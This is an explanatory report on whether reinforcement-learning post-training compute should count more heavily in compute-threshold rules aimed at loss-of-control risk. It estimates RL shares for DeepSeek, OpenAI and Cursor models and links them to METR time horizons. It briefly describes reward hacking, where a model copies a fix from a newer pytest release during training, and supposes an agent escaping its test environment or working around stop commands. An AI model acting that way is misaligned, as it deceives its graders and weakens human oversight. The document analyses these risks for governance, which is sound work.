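# How much weight reinforcement-learning compute deserves in judging and regulating loss-of-control risk

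## What reinforcement-learning post-training is and what has to be judged

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a stage in making large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. During post-training, the model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first used the method to make chatbots' answers more helpful. Since 2024 they have increasingly used it to produce models that reason at length and agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

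Reinforcement-learning post-training matters to regulators because the EU AI Act and some US state laws identify the most powerful models by how much computation went into training them. These laws count an operation the same whether it helped a model predict the next word of a web page or practise a long programming job. Whether the two uses deserve equal weight depends on how much each adds to the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

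### From text prediction to long tasks

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as a process in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge about language, facts and code but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

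Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of the output they want and train the model to reproduce them. This is still learning by imitation, so the examples limit what the model can learn from it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its outputs rather than on worked examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. The reward therefore measures approval rather than correctness. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the flattering manner of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on user preferences.

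In mathematics and programming, a program can score the model's work without human judgment by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the submitted code against tests. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the final result, whatever steps led there. No one shows the model how to reach the result, so it has to find steps that work by trial and error. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-4o to produce o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

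Developers have most recently extended reinforcement learning to tasks that need many actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes the agent, which is the model that decides what to do next, from the harness, which is the surrounding software that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and restarts it after errors. This matters when judging training because part of what looks like a model's independence may come from the harness. The survey treats how to separate the two contributions as an open measurement problem. Xiaomi's technical report on its newest language models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity tasks under several harnesses.

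The boundaries between training stages are not sharp. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi puts its models through "mid-training", which includes records of agents working on realistic tasks. Anyone estimating how much compute went into teaching a model to act has to decide whether to count such training.

### One coding task through one training step

One repair task in Xiaomi's report concerns pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. On Windows, pytest converted file paths to lower case, which broke the loading of a configuration file. The prompt is a description of the fault and a copy of the project from before the repair.

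From this one prompt the model makes 16 attempts, called rollouts. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so one attempt may open the right file at once while another may look elsewhere first. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes a rollout as a series of turns. In each turn the model writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and receives an observation, such as the file's contents or an error message. The rollout ends when the model submits a final answer. A rollout in Xiaomi's training is roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel.

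Software then tests each submitted repair. Tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. In the simplest scheme, a rollout that meets both conditions earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. *TRACE* (2026), another paper on training agents, stresses that the reward usually arrives only at the end of the rollout.

The weight update works by comparison within the group. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each rollout an "advantage", which in its plainest form is the rollout's reward minus the group's average:

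A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_16) / 16

Suppose that four of the 16 repairs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) The training program then changes the weights to make the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failed rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi filters such groups out, so useful tasks have to be near the limit of what the model can already do.

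Xiaomi uses 1,568 prompts in each training step, which produce about 25,000 rollouts and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens, and then repeats the process with the updated model. For the larger of its two models, generating the rollouts took 43.8% of the cost of this stage, updating the weights 43.5%, and grading the remaining 12.7%. Counting only the weight updates would therefore leave out more than half of that cost.

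In the basic scheme, every token of a rollout shares one advantage. Training therefore makes a careless command more likely if the repair succeeded, and a sound diagnosis less likely if a typing error in the last edit made the repair fail. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this the problem of temporal credit assignment, meaning that it is hard to tell which action produced the result when feedback is rare and late. Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty across the research they survey, with a single pass or fail becoming less informative as tasks get longer. Developers respond by adding finer signals. Xiaomi, for example, uses its grading compute to compare the solutions within a group, so two repairs that both pass can earn different rewards.

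A pass also does not show that the model did the work. In one rollout on the pytest task, the model installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired code there. A patch copied this way can earn the same reward as one the model worked out itself. Earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Xiaomi now deletes later project history and blocks network access to make this form of it harder.

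### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole of training. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full rate of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

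Heim and Koessler base their case for counting training compute on the scaling laws observed in pretraining. As compute grows, prediction error falls predictably, and models with lower error tend to be more capable across the board. More capable models could do more harm, either through misuse or by pursuing the wrong objective. Compute also has practical advantages over better measures of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Because compute tracks cost, small firms mostly stay below a regulatory threshold.

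Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they recommend it only as a first filter. A model that crosses a compute threshold should get a regulator's attention and closer testing, and those tests should decide what precautions it needs.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, whereas the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP and counts all the compute spent on improving a model before deployment. They argued that scaling laws described pretraining, that fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, and that developers repeat fine-tuning so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. The second argument fails if the later stages of training grow. The argument from scaling laws doesn't depend on their size, but it creates a difficulty for both sides. If the link between compute and capability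 was established for pretraining, it is unclear how much a FLOP of reinforcement learning should count, or whether it should count the same as a FLOP of pretraining.

### Loss of control, and what it takes

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries, although California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models both name the risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's definition, which is about people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes a narrower definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

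These wordings differ widely. An agent that escapes its test environment and runs outside it for a weekend before engineers stop it could fall under the Code's wording but would probably fall outside the narrower one. The broader sense is more useful for judging a training stage because it includes smaller failures that people could learn from before a catastrophe. In this sense, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

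*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people can cause loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly independent system. When the system's own conduct is the cause, loss of control requires both ability and propensity. The most important ability is autonomy, which means pursuing a goal over many steps without human direction. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. The relevant propensity here is a tendency to act against instructions or evade oversight. The Singapore Consensus also distinguishes ability from propensity, and treats how often and why systems use control-undermining capabilities as a separate topic of study.

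Ability and propensity need different tests because a model can have one without the other. A model that could copy itself to an outside server but never does has only the ability. One that works around every obstacle it meets, including a command to stop, but loses track of its task after ten minutes has the propensity without much ability. To measure ability, an evaluator gives the model a hard task and every encouragement to complete it. To measure propensity, the evaluator watches what the model does when a forbidden route is open and nobody has suggested taking it. A training method may raise one and leave the other unchanged, or even lower it. Reinforcement learning can also be used for safety training. Patel and AJ note that OpenAI used it, with a second model as judge, to make its reasoning models safer and less prone to needless refusals.

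### Three claims that can fail separately

The view that compute rules underrate reinforcement learning combines three claims: reinforcement learning takes a small share of training compute, each FLOP of it adds more loss-of-control risk than a FLOP of pretraining, and laws that count all FLOP equally therefore misjudge the risk of models.

The reinforcement-learning share is the compute used in the reinforcement-learning stage divided by the model's total training compute. It was reasonable to call this share small for models from 2024 and 2025. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that laboratories still used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. But they were already asking what it would take for reinforcement learning to match and overtake pretraining. Since then, Microsoft AI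 (2026) has described a training framework built for many thousands of reinforcement-learning steps, and Xiaomi has made scaling this stage the main theme of its report. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests, from experiments on small models, that the best share rises with the compute budget. The claim that the share is small needs checking against recent models before it is used to support other conclusions.

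There is an obvious argument that a FLOP of reinforcement learning carries more risk than a FLOP of pretraining, because long agentic tasks directly exercise sustained action towards a goal, which is what worries people, while text prediction exercises it only indirectly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, however, says that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that reinforcement learning, like prompting, mainly draws out abilities that are already latent, a process known as elicitation. He grants that the phases can blur, and that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without improving the prediction error he proposes to track. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

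Even if Pachocki is right about elicitation, reinforcement learning could still add a great deal of risk per FLOP. An ability that nobody can get a model to use poses little danger, and a short training stage could make it usable, even with pretraining still limiting what the model can do. The two stages also multiply each other's effects. The same reinforcement learning applied to a weak base model may achieve almost nothing, so there is no single correct way to divide the final risk between the stages. Experiments can establish only how much autonomy and how much bad propensity a given amount of reinforcement learning adds to a given base model, and the answers for autonomy and propensity may well differ.

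The legal claim depends on the inference marked by "therefore". A compute threshold only determines which models the law covers. If every model with heavy reinforcement learning already exceeds the threshold on pretraining alone, giving reinforcement learning more weight would bring no new models under the law. This holds even though the plain total seems to respond too little to reinforcement learning: adding an amount equal to 5% of the compute already spent raises the total by 5%, however much longer the model can now work unattended. If reinforcement learning's share of compute grew, the plain total would reflect more of it, but two models with the same total and very different training would still count as equal.

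## Estimating the reinforcement-learning share of a model's training compute

The reinforcement-learning share of a model's training compute can be estimated from its parameter count, the number of pretraining tokens, and the number of tokens it generated and was trained on during reinforcement learning. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, often publish some of these figures, but developers of closed models mostly don't. Even when all the figures are public, the share depends on what is counted and in which unit, so two published percentages may not be comparable.

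### The arithmetic

Parameters are a model's individual weights. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the token takes about 4 more, because the training program has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Pretraining does both for every token, so its compute is roughly

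6 × parameters × pretraining tokens

In reinforcement learning the model first writes the rollouts, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The training program then runs the finished text through the network again and works backwards, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The whole stage takes roughly

2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formulas count only these active parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, reports in its early 2025 analysis *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

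Suppose a developer took a model of that size and gave it an invented reinforcement-learning stage with 4.1 million prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout, learning from each rollout once. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Pretraining: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Tokens generated: 4.1 million × 16 × 10,000 = 656 billion
- Reinforcement learning: (2 + 6) × 37 billion × 656 billion = 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP
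- Reinforcement-learning share: 1.9 × 10²³ ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴ + 1.9 × 10²³) = 5.6%

The number of parameters cancels out of the share because it appears in every term, so the share depends on the ratio of reinforcement-learning tokens to pretraining tokens. Reinforcement learning has used as much compute as pretraining once the model has written and learned from three quarters as many tokens as it read in pretraining, or 11.1 trillion tokens in this example. At Xiaomi's 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per training step, the hypothetical developer would reach that point after 3,000 to 4,100 steps, which is a long but not extraordinary run.

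### What moves the share

Rollout length affects the share most. If the rollouts in the example were 100,000 tokens long, a little shorter than Xiaomi's, the share would be 37%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives 1 million output tokens as a reasonable guess for tasks at the limit of what current systems can do. At that length, the same number of rollouts would account for 86% of all training compute. A developer would probably cut the number of prompts before using that much compute. Still, the share measured on short mathematics problems is a poor guide to the share for long agentic tasks.

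The simple formula also underestimates the computation in long rollouts because it leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text grows. Epoch AI calculates that it needs as much arithmetic as the parameters after about 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek later redesigned attention to use only 2,048 selected earlier tokens for each token (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Two runs with the same parameter and token counts can therefore differ considerably in the number of operations they perform.

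Discarded rollouts also complicate the count. Developers generate more rollouts than they train on because, like Xiaomi, they filter out uninformative groups. A discarded token takes 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 8. If the hypothetical developer kept only one rollout in four but still trained on 656 billion tokens, the share would rise from 5.6% to 9.4%. If it instead generated 656 billion tokens in total and trained on a quarter of them, the share would fall to 2.5%. A published token count is therefore of little use unless the developer specifies whether it includes discarded tokens.

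When a language model grades the rollouts, its reading and writing also take compute. A grader as large as the model in training, reading every rollout once in full, would bring the share in the example to 6.9%. Larger graders can add much more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes travel-planning agents of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose developers used a far larger DeepSeek model to convert each plan into a form that software could score. If a grader with 37 billion active parameters read everything that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote, the grading would take 74 billion FLOP per token, compared with 56 billion for generating the token and training on it. The travel-planning grader read only the plans, so it used less compute than this.

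Compute spent on other models is harder to account for. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agentic search. It then used their output as training data for the final model. The compute spent on the specialists improved the final model, but a count of only the final model's own training would leave it out.

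A very low share can also mean that another company did the reinforcement learning, on a model whose output was then used as training data. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examines two models with very small reinforcement-learning stages. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates less than 0.01%, based on 90 steps of 64 problems each, with 8 attempts per problem and an assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt. Before that stage, both developers had fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models that had been through reinforcement learning. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini.

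### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Companies pay for chips by the hour, and chips spend much of each hour waiting. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert FLOP into money with the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

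They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, pretraining in the worked example would take 3.7 million GPU-hours on the H800 chips that DeepSeek used, and reinforcement learning would take about 436,000. Reinforcement learning's share is then 10.6% of GPU-hours, nearly double its 5.6% share of FLOP. If every chip-hour costs the same, its share of dollars is also 10.6%.

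Using the ends of the ranges gives estimates from 4% to 29% for the same run. The study's appendix uses an even lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. At 1%, reinforcement learning could take two thirds of all GPU-hours while performing under 6% of the operations.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less well partly because generating text token by token is less efficient than processing finished text in bulk. Scheduling also wastes chip time, because when all chips work in step, those with short rollouts sit idle until the slowest one finishes (Garg and Li, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). After experiments with open models, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis concluded that efficiency depends on matching the speed of the chips that generate rollouts to that of the chips that train the model on them. Cursor, which makes programming software, runs the two jobs independently.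 According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the generating chips can switch to newer weights mid-rollout.

A legal threshold in FLOP doesn't include the time chips sit idle, so reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours or dollars will usually overstate its share of the compute that counts toward the threshold.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek has disclosed more than any other developer of comparable models, and its reports cover three points in its development. It said that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. All post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, came to 0.2% of the total.

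DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model. The first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the company revealed this amount only in material accompanying the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. The whole R1 project took about 5% of the GPU-hours used for the base model and the project combined. Counting only the 41,000 hours for R1 itself lowers the share to about 1.5%.

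Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated R1's main reinforcement-learning run at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which it later put at about 20% of V3's pretraining. It assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and it called this the largest uncertainty in its calculation. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million rollouts, roughly a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed.

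With the disclosed numbers and an average of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per rollout, Epoch AI's formula gives 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero, or 0.2% to 0.4% of V3's pretraining compute. But R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours equal 3.8% of V3's pretraining hours. Both figures can be true only if utilisation was about 1% to 2%, compared with the 23% that Epoch AI calculates for V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistic. The low utilisation also explains why Epoch AI's cost estimate of about $1 million was only three or four times too high, while its count of operations was much further off.

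Disclosed figures therefore put R1's share at about 5% of GPU-hours, and estimates put it at well under 1% of FLOP. The 20% figure that still appears in older analyses should be dropped.

In December 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, or at least 9% of the two combined. This figure is only a lower bound. It covers post-training as a whole, and DeepSeek doesn't specify whether it includes the specialist models. But the increase from 0.2% for V3 is large under any reading, and DeepSeek presents it as deliberate. It argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers invested too little compute in post-training.

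### OpenAI's chart

OpenAI has given no comparable figures for its reasoning models. The best-known evidence is a chart from its o3 presentation that plots scores on a mathematics competition against training compute. Epoch AI reads it as showing that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered. Epoch AI infers that it covered only reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already solves about a quarter of the problems with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute could hardly have done that. The inference is sound, but it gives only the ratio between the two models' reinforcement-learning compute.

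The effect of a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute depends on its starting share. If reinforcement learning took 0.1% of o1's training compute, the same base model with ten times as much would have a share of about 1%. If it took 5%, the new share would be about 34%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord attributes OpenAI's large increases to their very low starting point. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly said in January 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was small for every company, but that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI calculated that if reinforcement-learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs by 2026. Its growth would then have to slow to the pace of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

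### Cursor's models

Cursor's Composer 1.5 is the clearest disclosed case of post-training using more compute than pretraining. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor announced that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for its previous coding model, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training compute exceeded pretraining compute, so it made up more than half of the total. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would have made up around 5% or more of the previous model's training compute, only a few months earlier.

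For its next models, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". The remaining 15% went into Moonshot's base. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that divides this 15% equally between Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5.

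Cursor has not published how much of the 85% was reinforcement learning. Composer 2, built on the same base as Composer 2.5, went through continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code before reinforcement learning. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, some of the 85% went to continued pretraining, and the reinforcement-learning share could be anywhere below 85%.

The chart allows a rough estimate of total training compute. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Kimi K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which implies 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Moonshot's base accounts for 6 × 10²⁴. On these figures, the base was below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and Cursor's further training took the model well past it. This estimate relies on a secondary report of the chart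 and assumes that the chart measures FLOP. If it measures GPU-hours, Cursor's share of the FLOP was probably smaller than the chart suggests. Even so, the example weakens the assumption that any model with heavy reinforcement learning will already have crossed a threshold in pretraining.

Cursor's figures don't transfer directly to companies that build their own base models. A company that downloads its base model for free can put its whole budget into later training, which naturally makes the reinforcement-learning share high. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Its reinforcement-learning share could fall even if it uses more compute for reinforcement learning than ever.

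### The rest of the research budget

All these shares describe the training of a single released model. Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research and development compute spending goes to such training. They took the spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026, matched it to models released about a quarter later, and estimated the cost of those models' final runs. They also included an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Final runs, including pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

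The estimates have wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to estimate, and the company's figure drops to about 12% without its video models. The study also measures spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

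The finding means that the reinforcement-learning share leaves out most of a company's compute. Trial runs to find out which tasks and rewards work, the training of specialist models, and the generation of synthetic data may all consist largely of reinforcement learning. A company could keep the share of its released model low by doing most of its reinforcement learning elsewhere and passing on the results as training text. Nothing suggests that companies do this to avoid regulation, since it is also good engineering, but it limits what can be learned from the share about how a model acquired its abilities.

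### Whether the share is still small

Set side by side, the figures rise steeply from late 2024 to 2026, although they mix units and sometimes cover all of post-training.

| Model | Share of training compute | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% of GPU-hours | All post-training | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5% of GPU-hours; under 1% of FLOP | Reinforcement learning, with a little data creation | GPU-hours disclosed; FLOP estimated |
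| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% of FLOP | Reinforcement learning | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Reinforcement learning | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Unknown; ten times o1's compute | Probably reinforcement learning | Inferred from a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 9% of cost | All post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 50% | All post-training | Disclosed |
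| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% | All training after the Kimi base | Disclosed |

There is no public figure to add to the table for the leading closed models of 2026. To estimate one, an outsider would need the number of active parameters, the number of pretraining tokens, and the number and length of the rollouts, all of which companies treat as trade secrets. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that laboratories are concentrating on scaling reinforcement-learning compute while continuing to refine pretraining. That agrees with DeepSeek's view of why closed models were ahead, but neither source gives a number.

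Several things could hold the share down. Large companies also train bigger base models, which increases pretraining compute. Epoch AI points out that the supply of hard problems with checkable answers is limited, so suitable tasks may run short. Ord argues that each additional unit of reinforcement-learning compute yields little, which would give companies a reason to stop adding more. Longer rollouts could raise the share, because a company that moves from mathematics problems to day-long programming tasks may use many times more compute even if it trains on fewer prompts.

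Reinforcement learning used a small fraction of training compute in the models of 2024 and early 2025, but this is no longer a safe general assumption. For a closed model released in 2026, the public evidence is consistent with a share anywhere from about a tenth to more than half, and the share could be lower if the company trained the model on the output of other models. If the share is near the top of that range, an argument for weighing reinforcement learning more heavily would have to rest on how much each operation contributes to risk.

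## Measuring how much autonomy reinforcement learning adds

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of autonomy, the time horizon. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text before any post-training. Comparing the two suggests that most of the growth in autonomy between 2023 and 2025 came from something other than better text prediction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so the rest of the evidence has to come from controlled experiments, mostly on small models and mathematics problems.

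### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts each task several times through a harness that lets it run commands and read the output. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the pattern:

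probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86 will complete about 80% of the tasks that take a person 20 minutes and about 20% of those that take 500 minutes.

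A model with a horizon of 100 minutes fails half the tasks that take people 100 minutes, though it may finish such a task in ten. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone for 100 minutes.

The result also depends on the harness and on how much text the model may write. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 reached a horizon of about 1.5 hours when METR let it use about 16 million tokens per task in one collection of tasks. Chen and colleagues treat METR's rising trend as a measurement rather than a law. Researchers still dispute whether the tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether success on tidy benchmark tasks carries over to messier work.

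### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average surprise of a model at each token of text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

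Mowshowitz reads the points off OpenAI's chart and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5 came out between the two, so its base model was presumably close to GPT-4's as well. Yet METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, 61 times as long. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even a full 20% reduction would leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes, 49 times GPT-4's horizon.

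Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they show only that most of the gain came from changes that barely affect a base model's prediction error on code. Reinforcement learning is one of at least five such changes.

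- Supervised data: developers fine-tuned models on worked examples of reasoning and tool use.
- Context length: GPT-4 launched with room for about 8,000 tokens of text, or 32,000 in an extended version. A model with so little room loses track of a long task unless its harness keeps notes for it.
- Harnesses: Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Software written since 2023 may therefore account for part of the gain.
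- Inference compute: reasoning models write far more text per task than GPT-4 did, and each token takes computation.

The last of these is hard to separate from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. GPT-4 would have achieved little with a million tokens because it hadn't learned to use them, while limiting GPT-5 to a thousand would waste much of its training. Because the gain depends on both the training and the longer outputs, how much of it to attribute to each is partly a matter of convention.

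### Whether the flat stretch is real

The inference also assumes that pretraining did not improve, and there are several reasons to doubt this. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model more to predict each time, and an equally good model gets a higher, and therefore worse, score. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a score of 0.91 with the new tokenizer would match 0.87 with the old one, and an apparently flat line would hide an improvement half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

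Measuring surprise per byte of text would remove the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, suggested this when he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with permission, the same test text.

Ord also worries, more broadly, that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. Even if the measurement were corrected, some of what comes next in a file would be unpredictable in principle, and nobody knows how much. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects that as models approach this limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A small change in log-perplexity therefore doesn't prove that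 pretraining has made little progress.

Most of these doubts are reasons to think pretraining may have contributed more to GPT-5's horizon than the flat line implies. But that extra contribution would have to be very large to explain a fifty- or sixtyfold gain. GPT-4 could already reason step by step with some success, but it could not keep working on a programming task for an hour.

The pattern changed in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki writes that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76, he says, began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. He attributes the steep fall in the score mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

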